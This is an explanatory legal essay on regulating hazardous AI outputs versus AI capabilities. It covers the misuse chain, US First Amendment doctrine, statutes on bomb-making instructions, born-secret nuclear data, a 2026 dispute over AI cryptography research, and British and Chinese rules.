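# Regulating hazardous AI outputs versus regulating AI capabilities

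## What a law can restrict: the answer, the model, access or materials

Artificial intelligence models can answer questions on almost any subject, including how to make weapons or break into computer systems. Governments that want to keep a model from helping someone cause mass harm have two main options. An output rule forbids particular answers or attaches liability to them. A capability rule instead puts duties on the developer of any model that can give such answers, or of any model that exceeds a proxy for ability, such as the amount of computing power used to train it. Governments can also use access rules, which limit who may use a model regardless of what they ask it, and much older laws on dangerous materials and acts. Much of the legal argument is American, because the choice among these approaches matters a great deal under the US Constitution's protection of speech.

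### How a model produces an answer

Most of the models in question are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. Each contains a network of simple processing units in layers, and a number called a weight records the strength of each connection between units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct the network's mistakes. The first stage of this training alone takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

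Once training ends, the model's weights stay fixed. When a user types a request, the text passes through the model's layers as numbers, and the model generates an answer, called the output, one fragment at a time. Each output belongs to one request, whereas the weights are used to produce every output the model could give. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

Before offering a model, developers usually train it further to decline some requests. Many also add a filter (also called a classifier), a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges hazardous. People can reach a closed model only through the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the filter or drop a customer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. This lets users keep private data there, and it helps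 researchers and companies that could not afford to train a model themselves. But nobody can recall the weights once they are released, and Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily. Their report also put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

A capability is what a model can do if nothing stops it. A model that refuses every question about toxins may still have the knowledge needed to answer them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes training a model to refuse harmful requests from suppressing the underlying capability so that the model can't answer them.

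How much a capability matters depends on what else the person could have used. Uplift is how much more someone achieves with a model than with the other sources available to them. Researchers measure it by giving two groups the same task, one with a model and the other with only the internet, and comparing the results. For biological weapons, the task has to be a harmless stand-in. Bengio and colleagues report that early studies found little or no uplift, while a more recent one, using models without the relevant safeguards, found substantial uplift.

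Much of the knowledge at stake is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of virology. Removing virology knowledge from a model, or filtering answers about it, might hinder a bioterrorist, but it might also hinder students and the scientists who fight disease.

### The chain from training to harm

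Suppose someone wants to poison a large number of people and looks for instructions for making the poison. A developer has already collected training data, built a model, and either published the weights or sold access. The person signs up, asks, and receives an answer or a refusal. Even with an answer, the person still needs ingredients, equipment and some skill to make the poison, and then has to get it to the victims.

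*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this kind of sequence the Misuse Chain and sorts possible interventions by the step they act on. Dividing the chain into six steps helps in sorting laws, because different people are responsible for each step.

| Link | What a law can do | Whom it binds | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Require tests or cleaner training data; restrict computing power | Developers; sellers of chips and cloud computing | Before harm |
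| Releasing weights | Set conditions for publication; require security against theft | Developers; sites that host models | Before harm, and only once |
| Giving access | Require identity checks; exclude some users | The company that runs the model | Before harm |
| Giving the answer | Forbid kinds of answer; require filters; impose liability | The company that runs the model | Before harm (filters) or after it (liability) |
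| Obtaining materials | Require licences; screen orders | Sellers and buyers | Before harm |
| Committing the act | Punish | The attacker | After harm, though the threat works earlier |

Rules on building a model apply at the point furthest from any injury. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2, and a legislature could require something similar for hazardous science. But because such rules apply before anyone has used the model, they have to rest on predictions about what it will be able to do and who will want it. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and a company's claim two years later to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a rule fixed to an absolute level of capability covers more and smaller developers each year, and perhaps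 one day private individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues think impractical and undesirable.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, regulating the developer has little effect. The only obvious parties left to regulate are hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. They can take copies down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Theft leads to the same situation without anyone choosing to publish the weights, so a rule about weights may also include duties to secure them.

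Anderljung and Hazell distinguish limits on what people may use a model for from limits on who may use it. For the second kind, they suggest customer checks like those at banks, which compare names against lists of known scammers or potential terrorists. Both kinds of limit depend on users going through the company's servers, so the company can't enforce them on an open-weight model running on a laptop.

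A law can also restrict the answer itself, which gives the user the hazardous information. Some laws already restrict AI outputs to prevent other harms. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law in October 2026 that defines a dozen "unsafe" features of companion chatbots and prohibits them in conversations with anyone under 18. The state attorney general's office can sue the developer, and the penalties can include shutting the chatbot down. The law has nothing to do with weapons, but a ban on hazardous instructions could also list forbidden behaviour and hold a company liable for it in court. It is less obvious than it looks that the company should be liable, since the user chose the question. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* examines this problem in export law,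 which restricts sending certain technical information abroad. The foreign user is the recipient, so the most defensible candidate for "exporter" is the company that deployed the model and gave the user access.

Controls on materials work the same way whether the buyer learned the method from a model, a textbook or a colleague. Anderljung and Hazell observe that the export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict chemicals and their precursors, and focus less on information about how to make them. In biology, the counterpart is screening orders for synthetic DNA. These rules avoid most of the free-speech difficulty because they mainly restrict goods rather than information. How much harm they can prevent is uncertain. Some experts hold that equipment, regulated ingredients and difficult procedures still stop most novices, but Bengio and colleagues judge the strength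 of those barriers hard to assess. Some harms also require no materials that a law could control. When a user asks for malicious software, the model's answer may itself be the working tool.

Criminal punishment is the last link, imposed after the misuse, but Bernardi and colleagues place its main effect much earlier, when a person decides whether to misuse the model at all. It offers little protection against an attacker who does not expect to survive, or against a harm so large that no later penalty is proportionate to it. These limits explain much of the interest in the earlier links.

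### How US courts review laws that burden speech

The First Amendment bars the federal and state governments from abridging the freedom of speech. Many laws burden speech without violating the amendment, and courts first ask what a law targets. A content-based law targets speech for what it communicates, as a ban on discussing a particular topic does, while a content-neutral law burdens speech for some other reason, as a noise limit does.

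The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) restates the First Amendment tests for laws that restrict speech. Content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which few survive: the government must show that its law is "the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling state interest". Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, and survive if they advance "important governmental interests unrelated to the suppression of free speech" without burdening much more speech than those interests require. A few kinds of speech, including fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct, fall outside the First Amendment, and a law that restricts only these kinds needs just a rational basis.

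Sorting laws this way takes judgment. *Paxton* concerned a Texas law that made websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The duty plainly depended on content, but six justices applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, reasoning that the burden on adults was incidental to the state's power to keep such material from children. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law "imposes that burden based on the speech's content" (quoted in Howe, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*, 2025).

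In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that barred companies from distributing or maintaining the video platform TikTok in the United States unless it left Chinese control. The Court described two ways a law can be content-based: it may single out speech by topic or message on its face, or it may look neutral but have a justification that depends on what the speech communicates. The Court found that the TikTok law did neither, though it threatened the speech of 170 million American users. The law applied because of who controlled the platform, the government defended it as a way to protect users' data, and TikTok could not have escaped it by changing what appeared there. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and they stressed that their holding was narrow.

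Applied to AI, that reasoning favours some rules over others. A ban on answers that explain how to make a weapon singles out text by topic, so if a model's answers count as speech, the ban looks content-based on its face. A law covering every model above a certain amount of training computation mentions no topic. A law covering models that are *able* to give weapons instructions is harder to classify. It regulates technology, but a developer can avoid it by making the model unable to produce certain text. TikTok had no comparable way to avoid the law it faced, and a challenger would surely emphasise that difference.

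A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, typically through a licence or a court order, and courts distrust it more than punishment afterwards. A licence requirement for releasing models would be called a prior restraint if courts treated models as speech. A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech for fear of a penalty. For example, a company that could be liable for hazardous answers might also block innocent questions that look similar. A law is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with what it may lawfully forbid, and vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

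### Regulating information or burdening every use

An output rule is attractive because it directly forbids giving dangerous instructions to someone who asks for them, and leaves the model's other uses alone. But it restricts information, so it may conflict with the First Amendment. Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to encounter ideas whatever their source, and that a company exercises protected editorial control when it selects training data and shapes guardrails. The second argument, if it succeeds, threatens capability rules too. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues instead that nobody is communicating when a model produces text, so there is no protected speech to abridge. Salib also thinks the constitutional question is unavoidable, because safety laws that work must limit what models may "say".

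An output rule also requires someone to judge each answer. Just Security reports that under export law, this analysis can take experts hours for one piece of technical information, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate. A company could avoid this work by blocking every doubtful answer, but that would severely limit the model's usefulness for research, teaching and ordinary engineering.

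A capability rule does not require such judgments about individual answers. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous capabilities or to take precautions against their use. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defends this approach on the ground that it restricts weights for what they do, since weights express nothing that any person wrote or could read. The article concedes that courts would still strike down a law forbidding models to criticise the government. The bill also partly concerned outputs, because developers could comply by installing safeguards against hazardous answers, so a capability rule can lead developers to filter answers just as an output rule can.

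A capability rule burdens legitimate users as well as attackers. If a developer delays or withholds a model because of what it could tell a poisoner, translators and chemistry students lose it too. Anderljung and Hazell accept that such restrictions may reduce legitimate use more than misuse, and would impose them only where other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene. Mass-casualty weapons clearly meet the condition on harm. Whether they meet the other two depends on how well filters and material controls work, and on whether a developer can remove one ability without damaging related ones.

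## Existing laws against dangerous instructions

US law already forbids some dangerous instructions. Most of the rules depend on what the person giving the instructions intends or knows, so a terrorist can commit a crime by handing over the same page that a chemistry teacher can share legally. Nuclear weapons law depends mainly on content, and treats certain information as secret from the moment it exists, no matter who worked it out. Legislators wrote both kinds of rule for human authors, and each is hard to apply to a chatbot's answer for different reasons.

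### Helping someone commit a crime

The federal law closest to an output rule is 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), which Congress passed in 1999. It prohibits teaching or demonstrating how to make or use explosives, destructive devices such as grenades, or weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information on the subject "by any means". The prosecution must also prove either that the defendant intended the information to serve a federal crime of violence, or that the defendant gave it to a particular person knowing that this person meant to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

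The statute's knowledge provision covers instructors who don't care how their instructions are used. A private tutor may be indifferent to whether the bomb ever goes off, but is still guilty if the pupil has explained the plan. Someone who posts a bomb manual on a public website has no particular reader in view, so the government has to prove the poster's own intent. A conversation with a chatbot looks more like private tutoring. So did the conduct of Jarrett Smith, a soldier at Fort Riley in Kansas, whose correspondents included an undercover FBI agent. Smith pleaded guilty under the statute in 2020 to distributing information about explosives online, and the judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison.

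In a 1997 report, the Department of Justice found that bomb-making information was already easy to get from libraries, bookshops and the internet. It advised Congress to limit any ban to people who intend the information to be used for a crime or know that it will be, largely because of the First Amendment.

The general federal rule on aiding and abetting, 18 U.S.C. § 2, covers help with any federal crime, including help given through words. In *United States v. Barnett* (1982), which involved a man who sold mail-order instructions for making the drug PCP, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment provides no defence merely because the help consisted only of words. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a prosecutor must show that the helper took some step to further the crime and intended to make it easier to commit. Someone must also commit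 the crime, whereas § 842(p) applies even if nobody builds anything.

Courts reconcile these laws with the First Amendment through the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct. It dates from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which the Supreme Court let a state stop union pickets meant to push an ice company into an illegal agreement. The speech must serve some other crime, because otherwise a legislature could get around the First Amendment by making the speech itself a crime. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Court upheld a ban on encouraging illegal immigration, but only after reading it narrowly to cover people who purposely solicit or assist particular violations. On that reading, the law is constitutional in large part because it applies only to speakers who act with that purpose.

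### The *Hit Man* case

In 1993 James Perry, a street preacher who had never killed anyone before, murdered an eight-year-old boy, the boy's mother and his nurse. The boy's father had hired Perry in order to get at a trust fund of nearly $2 million. Perry followed at least 20 instructions from *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, according to the journalist Jess McHugh in *When The AI Says To Kill*. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin Press, arguing that it had aided and abetted the murders by publishing the manual.

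A federal trial judge dismissed the case in 1996, relying on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). In that case, the Supreme Court reversed a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for a speech at a rally, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. *Hit Man* plainly does not meet that test for punishment, because Paladin published it ten years before the murders and its readers were not about to act on it.

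In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the appeals court reversed, holding that the First Amendment did not bar the families' claim, and sent the case back for trial. The court reasoned that *Brandenburg* protects advocacy, which works by changing what listeners want to do, whereas a detailed manual gives practical help to readers who may have already decided to act. If the imminence requirement applied to instructions, a person could teach a burglar to break into safes without liability as long as the burglary was a month away, and much ordinary aiding and abetting would become protected speech.

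Paladin made this easier by stipulating, to get an early ruling on the constitutional question, that it intended to attract and assist criminals, and that it both knew and intended that they would use the book to plan and carry out murders for hire. Few publishers would concede this. The court added that a jury could have inferred the intent without the stipulation, from the book's text and marketing. It also warned that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability where a publisher merely foresees or knows that someone could misuse the information. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 1999, before any jury had decided what Paladin intended, the company settled for what McHugh describes as undisclosed millions and stopped selling the book.

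Other judges have been less willing to set *Brandenburg* aside. In *McCoy v. Stewart* (2002), a different federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a former gang member who had advised a younger Arizona gang on how to organise itself, because the advice did not aim at imminent crime. The Supreme Court also declined to hear that case, though Justice John Paul Stevens wrote separately that the test for advocacy may not suit speech that teaches. The Court has not settled that question since.

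The legal scholar Eugene Volokh uses the term "crime-facilitating speech" for accurate information that some readers can use to commit crimes. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024), Volokh writes that whether the Constitution protects such speech is "a difficult and unresolved question". The question is hard because nearly all such speech also has lawful uses. An explanation of how locks fail, for example, is useful to locksmiths, novelists and people choosing a lock as well as to burglars. Volokh's longer treatment, *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), is sceptical of tests that depend on the speaker's purpose, since a jury can rarely tell a publisher who wants crimes from one who merely expects them. It proposes protecting such speech unless the speaker addresses a few people known to be likely to use it for crime, the speech has almost no lawful use, or the information could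 cause extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it also has lawful uses. No court has adopted the exception for extraordinary harm, but it would matter a great deal for AI because it would allow a ban on the worst instructions without any inquiry into intent.

### Applying the elements to a chatbot's answer

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a planned attack, asks how to build a bomb, and gets an accurate answer. This would be an easy case under § 842(p) if a human had written the reply, but with a chatbot, each element of the offense has to be examined separately.

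The statute applies to "any person", which in federal law includes companies but not computer programs, so the defendant would have to be the company or one of its employees. The company made the answer available, and "by any means" is broad enough to cover an automated service. There is a separate dispute over whether the answer is also the company's speech in the constitutional sense, but a prosecutor may not need to win it to show that the company distributed information.

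Knowledge is harder to prove. The user's plan is in the text that the model processed, but very likely no human has read it. Courts attribute to a company what its employees learn on the job, but they developed that doctrine for people who read and hear things, and it does not obviously extend to text that only a program has processed. Prosecutors can sometimes prove wilful blindness instead of knowledge, but under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company with a billion users can be certain that some of them are planning violence without believing that any particular user probably is.

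The Supreme Court has twice refused to treat that kind of general awareness as complicity. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), it rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use their platforms like anyone else. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it rejected Mexico's claim that gun makers had aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers when they knew generally that some were breaking the law. A plaintiff would point out that a chatbot gives wrongdoers tailored advice, which the defendants in these cases had not done. But tailored advice from a machine doesn't by itself show that any person knew of the wrongdoing.

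A company can gain knowledge of a user's plans once it starts monitoring conversations. McHugh writes that before a teenager shot and killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees had suggested to their supervisors that the company report the shooter's messages to the police, but the leadership decided that the messages did not meet its criteria. A company whose staff had read a user's plans and then let the model continue to supply bomb-making instructions would have a poor defence on the knowledge element. Awkwardly, a company that reviews dangerous conversations therefore acquires knowledge that a less careful competitor lacks.

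Intent is harder than knowledge to prove against an AI company. Paladin conceded that it wanted criminals as customers, whereas the large AI companies forbid such uses in their terms, train models to decline and pay for filters, which suggests the opposite purpose. Volokh concludes that if the law punishes only purposeful distribution, an AI company would be immune unless the employees responsible for the software were deliberately trying to promote crime. The court in *Rice* treated marketing as evidence of intent, and some developers do advertise "uncensored" models, but advertising a model that answers everything is weaker evidence than marketing one to murderers.

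The user has the intent that § 842(p) requires, but the statute punishes people who give instructions, and the user received them. Prosecutors also cannot charge the user and the chatbot with conspiracy, which requires an agreement between at least two persons. They can charge the user with the attack, or with attempting it once preparations have gone far enough. But there may be nobody to charge for giving the instructions, even though that is exactly what the statute is meant to prevent.

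Some AI cases fit the existing law. A user who passes a model's answer to an accomplice has distributed it knowingly. An employee who sees a user's plan and approves the model's reply has also done so. Someone who alters an open-weight model to answer questions about explosives and then posts it for a violent group has the required intent. The dispute would be over whether a file of weights is "information pertaining to" making a bomb.

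A legislature could close the remaining gap by requiring a less culpable mental state. Volokh thinks that if ordinary publishers can be liable for knowingly distributing crime-facilitating speech, which is possible, AI companies might be too. He thinks liability for negligence is unlikely, because lower courts have been sceptical of it where speech leads a third party to do physical harm. "Knowingly" would also need a definition. In libel law, Volokh suggests, a company could be treated as knowing if it has been told that its model repeats a particular falsehood and does nothing. From a similar notice about a hazardous answer, the company would learn what its model gives out but not what any user plans to do, which is essential under § 842(p). A new law could drop that requirement, but it would then punish the distribution of dual-use information to everyone, and the strongest argument from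 *Hansen* and *Rice* would no longer be available.

### Nuclear information that is secret from birth

Congress restricted information about atomic energy largely without regard to the speaker. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. The acts extended into peacetime the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

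Ordinarily, information is open until an official classifies it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, however, "restricted data" is classified from its creation, even if a private person worked it out without access to government files. Lawyers call such data "born secret". The category covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material that goes into them, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has removed it from the category. A person's intent doesn't affect whether data is restricted, but it does matter under the act's criminal provisions. Anyone who communicates restricted data intending to injure the United States, or with "reason to believe" that it will be used that way, commits a crime, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop a person who is about to do so.

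*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) is the main test of the born-secret rule. The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees for an article in the magazine *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works. His sources were public. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it set out certain concepts that nobody had disclosed "in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he feared an irreversible mistake and, with evident reluctance, issued a preliminary injunction. US courts have rarely imposed such prior restraints on the press. The injunction lasted about six months. While the appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the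 case, the magazine ran the article, and no higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

Three years earlier John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, had designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, the government classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute. Phillips had wanted to show that if a below-average physics student could design a bomb, the safeguards that mattered were the ones on plutonium.

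The government has used this power less often on new private knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists, which had earlier claimed there was only one case, now reports three: a uranium enrichment process called SILEX, a similar laser technique, and, as one former official recalled, some of the fusion technology that the company KMS Fusion developed in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission instructed "any person" who had demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes to notify it. The *Progressive* dispute was different, according to the Federation, because Morland had pieced together information that the government already knew and had classified. An AI model might reassemble an old secret from public fragments, as Morland did, or find something new.

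### Could a model be restricted data?

Zhang and Henderson argue that the act may well apply to AI already. A model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon may be communicating restricted data, and drawing only on public sources would be no defence, since Morland did the same. They expect a "high chance" of liability. That seems too confident, because it rests on one trial court's preliminary ruling. The ruling binds no other court, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could review it. But a company deciding what to release has to plan for what the government might attempt, and the act lets officials seek an injunction before any harm occurs.

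Zhang and Henderson also suggest that if an open-weight model contains nuclear information the public can retrieve, the weights themselves, or the part of them responsible, might be born secret from the moment of training. With a closed model, the company can filter what reaches the user, and only the answers that get through would be restricted data. The same model could therefore be legal to run on a company's servers but illegal to publish. This theory would turn a rule about information into something very close to a rule about capabilities. It would be hard to apply, though, because what a model has learned about physics is spread through its weights along with everything else, and a model able to derive a design may not contain that design in any form an inspector could identify. Zhang and Henderson treat models that do autonomous research, and could reconstruct secrets by using tools,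 as a separate open question.

The "reason to believe" requirement would protect developers less than they might hope. Judge Warren largely assumed it was met once the government had shown that the article could cause injury. AI companies have also made statements that a prosecutor could quote. In October 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that it thought the industry was substantially closer to real risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Zhang and Henderson think such warnings could help show that a developer had reason to expect harm. As with monitoring, the companies that look hardest for danger would be producing evidence that could be used against them.

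A developer also cannot easily check whether its model has revealed secret information, because the list of what is secret is also secret. Anthropic developed its filter for nuclear conversations with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. Smaller developers lack such contacts, so Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and set up a regular process for evaluating models. They also warn that the federal act may override state laws on the same subject, including the nuclear parts of bills like California's SB 1047.

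They end by doubting the whole approach. Morland and Phillips reconstructed nuclear secrets from public material, without any AI. If an average person can soon do the same with a model's help, they suggest, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps toward a weapon instead. This is persuasive for nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs material that is very hard to get and already guarded by states. It is less persuasive for harms where information is most of what an attacker needs.

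### The cryptography dispute of late 2026

Cryptography keeps messages, payments and passwords secret, and someone who learns of a weakness in a widely used method may need little besides computers to exploit it. In 2026 AI models began to find such weaknesses. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the US government. According to the companies, the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The government now wants everyone to adopt those standards faster.

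By then the press had reported that the government wanted more than disclosure. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Google had paused as well, and that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request from the administration but calls it unclear whether all the companies complied, and the joint statement mentions no pause. On December 8 the NSA pushed back against the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It is well supported that there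 was some request, but its terms and effects remain disputed.

The Reuters story, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), describes three further proposals that the NSA had shared with the companies. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, which would restrict who may do the research. Companies would limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses using their models, which is in effect an output rule. The NSA would see significant findings first, which would resemble requiring a licence to publish if the agency could also hold them back. Reuters could not establish whether any of the proposals would be legally binding, or which agency would enforce them.

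Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) likewise calls the NSA's legal authority unclear. Mathematics has no equivalent of the born-secret rule. The executive order on ordinary classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which normally excludes a company's own theorem. Export law might cover some transfers abroad. Otherwise the arrangement depends on the companies' consent, which the government has other ways to encourage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly consented, calling encryption "a little bit of special case" in which the government is right to decide who sees what and when.

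Anthropic and OpenAI have also restricted themselves. They have limited access to the findings, are not publishing their methods or exact timelines, and are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models so that these do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Physicists set a precedent in 1940, before the United States had entered the war, when a group led by Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold papers on nuclear fission. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* credits this with a success. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor, and German scientists, who had measured it wrongly, turned to a material they could never get enough of. But another American group published a clue to plutonium that year, and a Soviet physicist noticed that US journals had stopped publishing on fission and correctly inferred that the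 United States was working on a bomb. A public statement that weaknesses exist encourages a rival at least as much as that silence did.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), supports holding back discoveries that threaten systems in use while people assess and fix them. Goldwasser objects to slowing discovery itself, because trust in a cryptographic method comes from years of failed attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical result will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, similarly holds that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

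*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) criticizes the NSA's reported plans and cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device that would have given the government a way to read messages. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government later abandoned it. Delay is also a concern. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and noted that some estimates place Chinese models only about 90 days behind American ones.

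VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worry, reasonably, that China might steal the unfinished work, and the labs are responsible for their own security. That is a reason to guard results closely, which the companies say they are doing. It is a reason to halt the research only if rivals would not make the same discoveries on their own. Cryptography also differs from bomb design in a way that supports Goldwasser's position. Users who know that a cipher is weak can replace it, whereas knowing exactly how a weapon works gives the public little protection against it. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought the replacement of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. A ban on models finding such weaknesses would have removed both the danger of misuse and the reason to replace the systems sooner.

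### Britain and China

In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, and since 2019 also to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. The prosecution need not show any terrorist purpose. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords held that the information must by its nature call for an explanation, which excludes a train timetable, and that the defendant must have known what sort of information it was. The defendant then has to offer a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research. The defendant in *R v G*, a prisoner with schizophrenia, said he had collected the material to annoy the prison staff, which the Lords held was not a reasonable excuse.

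A user who obtains bomb-making instructions from a chatbot and saves them clearly falls within section 58. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the instructions, so there is no need to prove a guilty mind behind the chatbot's answer. However, the offence largely doesn't reach the company, and it puts curious people at risk of prosecution for what they read. A similar law would face a strong legal challenge in the United States, where courts recognise a right to receive information.

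China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, hold providers responsible as the producers of the content their services generate, whatever the user intended. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and prohibit content including incitement to overthrow the state, promotion of terrorism, and obscenity. A provider that finds illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the matter to the authorities.

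A technical document from 2024 sets numerical thresholds for refusals. The provider must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider must also keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. An American output rule could usefully borrow the second test, which penalises a company for blocking too much. Borrowing the list of forbidden content would raise a First Amendment problem, because the provider's duty to suppress instructions for terrorism also covers protected political speech.

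## Whether a model's answers are protected speech

Suppose a US state adopted only the part of China's approach that deals with weapons, and imposed a large fine on any company that offers the public an AI model that gives expert-level instructions for making a biological or chemical weapon. Because the law singles out answers by topic, the state would have to satisfy strict scrutiny if those answers are protected speech, but may need little more than a legitimate reason if they are not. No appellate court has decided whether they are protected, and scholars disagree mainly because they disagree about whose speech an answer could be.

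Any First Amendment protection for a model's answers has to come from the rights of people, not the model. These may be the people behind the company that built it, or users, who may want to receive the answers or use them in their own speech. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes a federal appeals court's refusal to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie, a talking cat, because a cat is not a person under the Bill of Rights. Lawyers now cite that decision in chatbot cases.

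### The user's right to receive an answer

Volokh, who wrote on the question in 2023 with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, thinks the user's right to listen is the most likely ground for protection. On this view, the First Amendment protects receiving information as well as speaking, even when the source has no First Amendment rights. A model's answer gives its user information, so a law that forbids the answer burdens the user's right. Since the sample law picks out answers by topic, a court that accepts this view must apply strict scrutiny.

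Supreme Court precedent supports the premise about listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American addressee, not those of the foreign publisher. Volokh adds that Americans have a right to read Aristotle and Galileo, who have no constitutional rights themselves. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) lists eight Supreme Court decisions from 1943 to 2017 that support a right to receive information. Some offer weaker support because only four justices joined the main opinion in the case on school libraries, and Barthold concedes that another decision rested partly on privacy in the home.

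In all of these cases, however, a person had composed the material. Volokh answers that the usual reasons for protecting speech (democratic self-government, the search for truth, competition among ideas) apply to the reader regardless of where the text came from. This argument is persuasive for an answer about abortion law or climate change and seems less so for a nerve gas recipe, but courts cannot easily make an exception on that ground. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to create new categories of unprotected speech by weighing the value of the speech against its harm to society. If users have a full right to receive a model's answers, that right covers weapons instructions too, unless they fall under an existing exception, such as the one for speech integral to crime.

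A legislature might reply that users are entitled only to the information left after the state regulates the company. Barthold answers with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which Los Angeles convicted a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without having to prove that he knew what was in it. The Court struck down the ordinance because a seller who is liable for every book will stock fewer, and the public will lose access to lawful ones. The Court assumed that most books are protected, so *Smith* can't establish that AI answers are. If they are, the case exposes a flaw in the sample law, which punishes the company for an answer that nobody there knew about.

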